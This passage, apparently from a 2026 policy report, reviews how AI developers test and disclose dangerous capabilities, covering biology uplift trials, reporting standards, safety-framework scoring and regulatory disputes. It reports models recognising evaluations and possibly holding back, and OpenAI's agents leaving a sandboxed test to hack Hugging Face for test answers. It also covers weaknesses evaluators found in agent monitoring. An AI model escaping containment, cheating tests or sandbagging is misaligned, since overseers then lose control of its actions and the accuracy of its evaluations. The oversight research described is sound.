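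AI models greatly help beginners with written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, though each did many of them both with and without AI.

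In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) looked for the same benefit in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to use the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone and had to choose their own materials and methods. Their tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

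The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Few people had expected this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

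The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. There were signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they took about six days less. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

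Beginners' lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, only partly explains the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reanalysed the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several wrong pieces along with the right ones. Their notebooks show that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, which suggests that the manual work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

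Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, so a model should be most useful there, but the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models did badly on poorly written questions. Benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because experts write their questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poor questions better. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that written scores translate directly into real help, but it doesn't justify assuming that current models give beginners little help.

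*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, written tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. While models scored below experts on written tests, a developer could reasonably argue that they would not help much in a laboratory. Once a model beats the experts, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's troubleshooting questions, its score no longer supports that argument, but it doesn't prove that a novice could succeed with the model's help either.

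Laboratory trials could settle more of this, but they are slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as some written benchmarks, and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the written tests are still a useful guide. If a law requires a report with each new model, developers will mostly submit scores from written tests, because they have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

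### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. The rate varies by model and test, and researchers have measured it in different ways, so there is no single reliable figure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

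A model that knows it is being tested may behave unusually well, which can mislead an evaluator who wants to know how it would choose to behave. Recognition is less of a problem for a capability test, because it makes the score misleading only if the model holds back. The rate at which models recognise tests doesn't measure how often they hold back.

Testers have some ways to check whether a model that fails a test really lacks the ability. Google DeepMind's paper recommends active elicitation partly because it can expose a model that someone has altered to fail a test while keeping the ability. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can better distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real limit. Neither method is certain to work, and an evaluator who can only query the finished product may be unable to use them.

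Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that finds the answer key gets credit for an ability it may not have. In a hacking test, however, the cheating can be more informative than the score. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they demonstrated a skill that testers would want to know about. A developer that discarded such a run as invalid and reported only the remaining scores would leave out its most alarming result.

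### What a report has to contain

Readers can't correct for any of these errors unless the developer describes the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, AI companies and other organisations, because developers' reports often lacked basic details of method. It covers written tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

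- **Relevance:** which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, of what type, and how people or software graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods testers used to get the best performance.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
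- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** how the results support the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, any notable disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports only that it "did not observe" an ability to break into hardened computers. A fuller report would state that the release version of the model, with its safeguards off, failed all 100 attempts at each of ten tasks. It would add that each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens and that the model's partial progress stopped improving after 20 million. Readers could then infer that the success rate on any one task is probably below 3%, and that raising the token limit alone would be unlikely to change the result.

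Some of these details could help an attacker or reveal a sensitive test question. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report.

STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet every criterion with an easy test and little elicitation, although an expert reader could see this from the report. It also has no criterion for whether the model recognised the test. AISI asks for more specific information about elicitation, including any limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, while McFadyen and colleagues want developers to report scores at a range of token limits. Readers of outside evaluations also need to know what the evaluator could examine. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, from questioning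 the model with minimal background information to inspecting and retraining it with full documentation.

Academic researchers often leave out the same details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of published evaluations of language models. Many recent models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, which can change a score considerably. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether the setting was on, and only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the date of the test. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and calls for journals to enforce it. Academics had much less reason than an AI company to hide a weak test, so their omissions suggest that carelessness alone can make a report hard to interpret. A developer could probably meet California's reporting duty without giving most of the details that STREAM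 asks for.

### Large changes still show

A test can be too imprecise to measure an ability and still show that it has grown. If one model succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts and its successor in 16 of 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. AISI makes a similar argument about its hacking tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as warning that no single benchmark result is a precise measure of capability, but also as finding that the direction of change and the rapid growth were consistent across models, methods and independent data. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than expected from the earlier trend.

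Imperfect results are worth collecting, especially if a regulator mainly wants early warning, but they are less helpful for deciding whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. They can also show the right direction of change but the wrong speed. AISI's estimated growth rate for hacking ability rose by about 60% when it raised the token limit to 50 million. A test also stops giving warnings once models can pass nearly all of it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so those tasks could not measure how much more the models could do.

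Testers also need to keep conditions the same when comparing models over time. A developer that lowered its token limit between two models could publish similar scores for both, even if the second was much more capable. Readers could notice this only if the developer disclosed both limits.

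## What AI developers' published reports contain and how often they test

Several groups have scored developers' safety frameworks and system cards against checklists. Most scores are low, usually because the company described its tests too vaguely for anyone to check them. A high score is less informative, because a company can describe its good results in detail and omit bad ones.

### How firmly safety frameworks commit companies

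*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets in exemplary detail. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

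The standard was deliberately ambitious, but a framework that used the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Vague promises lowered the scores. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes typical wording: Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to do so "when available and feasible". A company could use no outside evaluator for a particular model and still say it had kept such a promise. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

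These scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Meta scored 21%, one point more than Google DeepMind, because its framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card. Its draft framework also contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4's cyber results exceeded. The final version, released in August, omitted those thresholds.

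Companies revise their frameworks often, and readers can easily miss what has changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined 392 material changes across eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement. In these, the companies clearly identified 36% of the changes, gave only the general kind of change for another 34%, and didn't mention the remaining 30%. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model accelerates AI research.

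Across all 12 revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. AI models did much of the classification and Zhu settled the disputed cases, with no second person to check. The models' classifications differed mostly on whether an explanation was clear or only partial, so the share of changes that companies did not mention at all, 30%, is more dependable than the 70% figure.

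### What system cards leave unexplained

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, to three system cards from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed available. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-described test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three cards gave an example question, fully described how the model's capabilities were elicited, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

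Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

OpenAI's system card listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had reported its scores truthfully, but the easier format did not show o3's improvement.

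The year's most extensive scoring of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so the grades are informed opinions and small differences between companies mean little.

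The index also found no public sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned independent experts to verify their dangerous-capability tests and judge the tests' quality for the models it examined. Several had let outsiders run separate tests, but those don't confirm that a company fully reported its own.

None of these scoring methods can detect a result that a company left out. A company that ran ten biology tests, got two alarming results and published only the other eight in detail would probably score higher than one that published all ten briefly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Unlike clinical trials, AI tests have no public register that would reveal missing results.

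### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Outsiders can sometimes notice that a report omits an assessment if the company committed to it in advance. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that California's law requires. It contains risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. Every tier has its own safeguards. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

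The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argues that OpenAI must follow the rules it chose for itself. The missing loss-of-control assessment stands out because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It cites its system cards and its older Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra Critical for cyberattack. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements.

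This defence is stronger for cyberattack than for loss of control. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical for cyberattack has learned at least as much as a tier would reveal. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so no rating can take the place of a tier there. OpenAI does publish some relevant evidence. Its card for GPT-5.5, for example, covered deception and included Apollo Research's outside evaluation of sabotage. Such tests could support a tier, but readers can't tell from them which tier OpenAI would choose.

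If OpenAI assigned tiers but did not publish them, it may have left out results that the law requires it to summarise. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could argue that its other assessments fulfil the same promise, and a court would have to decide whether the framework's wording allows this.

OpenAI and The Midas Project had already argued over wording in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", according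 to Fortune (2026). The ambiguity helped OpenAI by making it harder for critics to prove that the company had broken its commitment.

California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over either complaint. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project that there were three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. Such disputes would be easier to settle if the state required developers to define when they will assess a model and what they will publish.

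### Tests before and after the laws took effect

The table below compares system cards from before August 2025, when the EU's duties began, with later ones. The 2025 counts cover the chemical and biological benchmarks that Reed and colleagues scored, and the later counts come from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets. They exclude trials with human participants and red-teaming exercises. A benchmark with several parts counts as one test.

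| Developer | System card in 2025 | Chemical and biological tests | Later system card | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests | AI research tests | Outside evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May) | 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 (April) | 4 | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
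| xAI | Grok 4 (July): missing at release | – | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Reed and colleagues did not count cyber tests, AI research tests or outside evaluators, so the table includes those only for the later cards. xAI's later card came out before California's law took effect, so it can't be used to judge the law's effect.

For the three companies with a card in both periods, the total number of chemical and biological tests rose from 13 to 14. Anthropic's count fell by two, OpenAI's rose by three and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. If the duty to report had a strong effect on all developers, these counts would probably have moved in the same direction, but three companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

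The kinds of tests changed more than the number. OpenAI repeated three of its four earlier tests and added four others, including tests of protein design and DNA design. The design tests help OpenAI judge whether a model has reached the Critical level for biology, so it probably added them because its models had become more capable. Anthropic's two lists share only two tests, both in virology.

A count of tests also ignores how much work each one takes, since a short quiz counts as much as an exercise that takes a model hours. Trials with human participants are among the most expensive tests, and the latest cards contain fewer of them. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's cards have not mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5. Fear of having to report a bad result could explain the decline, but so could cost. By the time of Opus 4.7, Anthropic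 also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, so a trial of Opus 4.7 would have revealed less about the greatest danger.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared with the model but refers readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for test details. The Future of Life Institute's sheets list no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. These companies may have tested without publishing anything, which the EU Code often allows.

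Meta is the clearest example of a company that began reporting more. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers. In 2026, Meta published a long report on its Muse Spark model, covering chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Eight outside organisations helped with the testing or prepared for it. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so California's law may have had some influence. But Muse Spark was also capable enough that Meta rated its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, which would have been a reason to test it thoroughly regardless of the law.

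None of this shows what developers would have done without the laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested voluntarily before 2025, and their models have since improved enough to make some old tests useless and some new ones necessary. Voluntary openness may also have been declining. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. All nine prepared a transparency report for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. If companies would otherwise have published less, a law that kept reporting steady would appear to have had no effect.

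No published study appears to have isolated the laws' effect on testing. Zhu's study comes closest, but it covers revisions to companies' frameworks rather than testing. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 60% of the material changes in revisions made before January 2026 and 67% of those in later revisions, even though California by then required companies to justify such changes.

The two figures are hard to compare because the later group includes three companies with no revision in the earlier one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu makes no causal claim. The study suggests requiring a list of every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

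### Models that only the developer uses

Developers don't have to publish what they learn from testing models they haven't released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff.

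They would start with four questions that they consider useful and cheap to answer:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- How does the company review changes to the systems that train its frontier models, and what share does a human expert check?

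The question about abilities would do the most to reveal unpublished test results. If an internal model became much better at cyberattack than any model on sale, a regulator could learn of it months before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a short summary and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices. Confidential reports reduce the damage to a company's reputation, but the regulator may still object to their contents.

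Someone would also have to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But they acknowledge that a developer could understate a risk that nobody else can examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* finds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. METR has since tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so such access is feasible.

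### Reports at fixed intervals

METR argues that regular reports remove the rush before a launch. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 March and a rival plans to launch on 8 March. If the developer must report before release, every extra day of testing delays its sales. If it must report at the end of each quarter instead, it can launch on 1 March and continue testing for another 30 days.

However, customers would then use the model for a month before the report arrived. A fixed schedule therefore works best alongside some testing before release, at least for the most serious dangers. The early test could be enough to decide whether the model needs strong safeguards, and the later report could cover slower work, such as long cyberattack attempts or laboratory trials.

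A fixed reporting schedule suits internal models better, because they have no launch date and developers may keep changing them. Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test the alignment of Mythos Preview before giving the model to many of its staff, so a report due at that point could have contained very little. Fixed dates also make a missing report obvious, whereas an official may not know that a company has started using a new model internally.

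Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. The extra trigger prevents a large jump in ability from going unreported for almost three months. But they admit that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush or to report poorly, a problem that fixed dates help avoid. A company would also have to decide for itself what counts as significant. To limit the work, they favour short reports when little has changed and fuller ones after a major advance.

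California could require a developer to file its quarterly summary even if it has assessed nothing, and to list the dangers it did not test for. If a developer reported for three quarters in a row that it had not tested for biological dangers, officials would know to ask about it.

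## Cases from 2026 in which a developer's account met outside evidence

Readers of a developer's report usually have no outside evidence to compare it with. In 2026 they had some in at least three cases: another company detected an attack by OpenAI's agents, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and three safety researchers publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them.

### The Hugging Face breach

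On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, carrying out the whole attack by itself. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents. As Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Staff had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in the public product and had confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

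OpenAI's voluntarily published summary left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how strongly the instructions pushed the models to succeed, how OpenAI had detected the breach, and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. The first question matters because an escape from a badly secured environment would mainly indicate poor precautions, while an escape from a well-secured one would suggest that the models were more capable than OpenAI had expected.

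OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to investigate. Their staff worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

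The breach was not the only one of its kind. Outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

### Why OpenAI may not have had to report it

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Three of the four branches of its incident definition require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that none of these applies, even though the agents got out of OpenAI's control.

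The remaining branch, on deception, applies only if an incident meets all of several conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

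The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach probably meets this condition. The agents were being evaluated, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach did limited financial damage and hurt nobody, and Arnold and Llerena see only a distant connection between it and the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential harm to some extent. A prosecutor could reply that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control,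 and that OpenAI's agents had just done both on a small scale.

This reply has some merit, but California doesn't seem to accept it. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

The definition also requires a company to establish whether its model deceived it, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report, even though officials want the report partly to help them answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. That test would easily cover the Hugging Face breach, though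 a company could still argue that an event was expected.

Other American laws add little. Merken and Scarcella explain that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, but after an attack like this one that duty would fall mainly on the victim. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that advertises its safety while concealing known dangers, but this penalizes misleading people and doesn't create a duty to report.

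The European Union may take a stricter view. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The argument therefore applies better to OpenAI's unreleased model than to GPT-5.6, which had been available as a preview since June. A very broad reading of the exemption would also be hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice, which expects developers to evaluate their models before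 release. Whether or not the Commission accepts the exemption, the breach happened about two weeks before its enforcement powers began.

### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May, months before its better-known November assessment, but called the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

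The next dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as an early warning, and in August it publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

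METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

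Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate. But a speed-up of 1.3 would also have been "not yet by a factor of 2", so readers could not tell that the company was almost at its threshold or that it was unsure whether it had crossed it. A ban on false statements does little to prevent this kind of understatement. SB 53 doesn't cover automated AI research, so Anthropic's main reason to report on it was its own safety policy.

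METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than a review of the report. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

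Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's public evidence for this comes mainly from an index that combines the scores from many benchmarks. The results depend heavily on the method, as figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

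| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty in both numbers is much larger than that gap.

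The public figures therefore can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Other evidence might, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other companies speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

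The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help its rivals do the same. If faster research is dangerous, publishing the account could increase the danger. But Anthropic would want to keep such information from competitors even if it posed no danger, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in exchange for the assessment, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. This would get the evidence to people who could act on it without giving it to rivals, provided Congress kept it secret.

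Anthropic has since changed its position on the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it had observed in current models.

### Evaluators who work inside developers

METR's assessment was a better check than an outside reader could make, but Anthropic controlled its limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

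For the November assessment, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The terms of an earlier METR review were much worse. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not redact anything, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

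*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a standing arrangement in which independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices with about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. They could see internal systems, talk to staff and read documents, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already host on-site inspectors.

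The evaluators would first examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Serious problems the company left unresolved would go to its board, and in extreme cases to a government.

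Two short trials suggest that outside evaluators with such access can find weaknesses in developers' monitoring systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and discovered several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's equivalent system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An evaluator who left after a few weeks would have trouble doing so, and permanent access would make it easier.

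Evaluators on site would also see more trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and companies may fear that the evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or illegal. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, restricting what they take away, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. However, employees may speak less freely when a company supervisor is in the room.

The proposed limit on redactions might not have released much of the evidence on Anthropic's research pace. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it would help competitors, and the paper would allow redactions of sensitive information. Giving a government office a confidential copy would be a more direct remedy. The three starting areas also do not include dangerous-capability tests.

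Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems in October. These promises are voluntary, so a company can withdraw from them just when the findings become awkward.

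### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company still depends on employees to explain the data and point out what to examine. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

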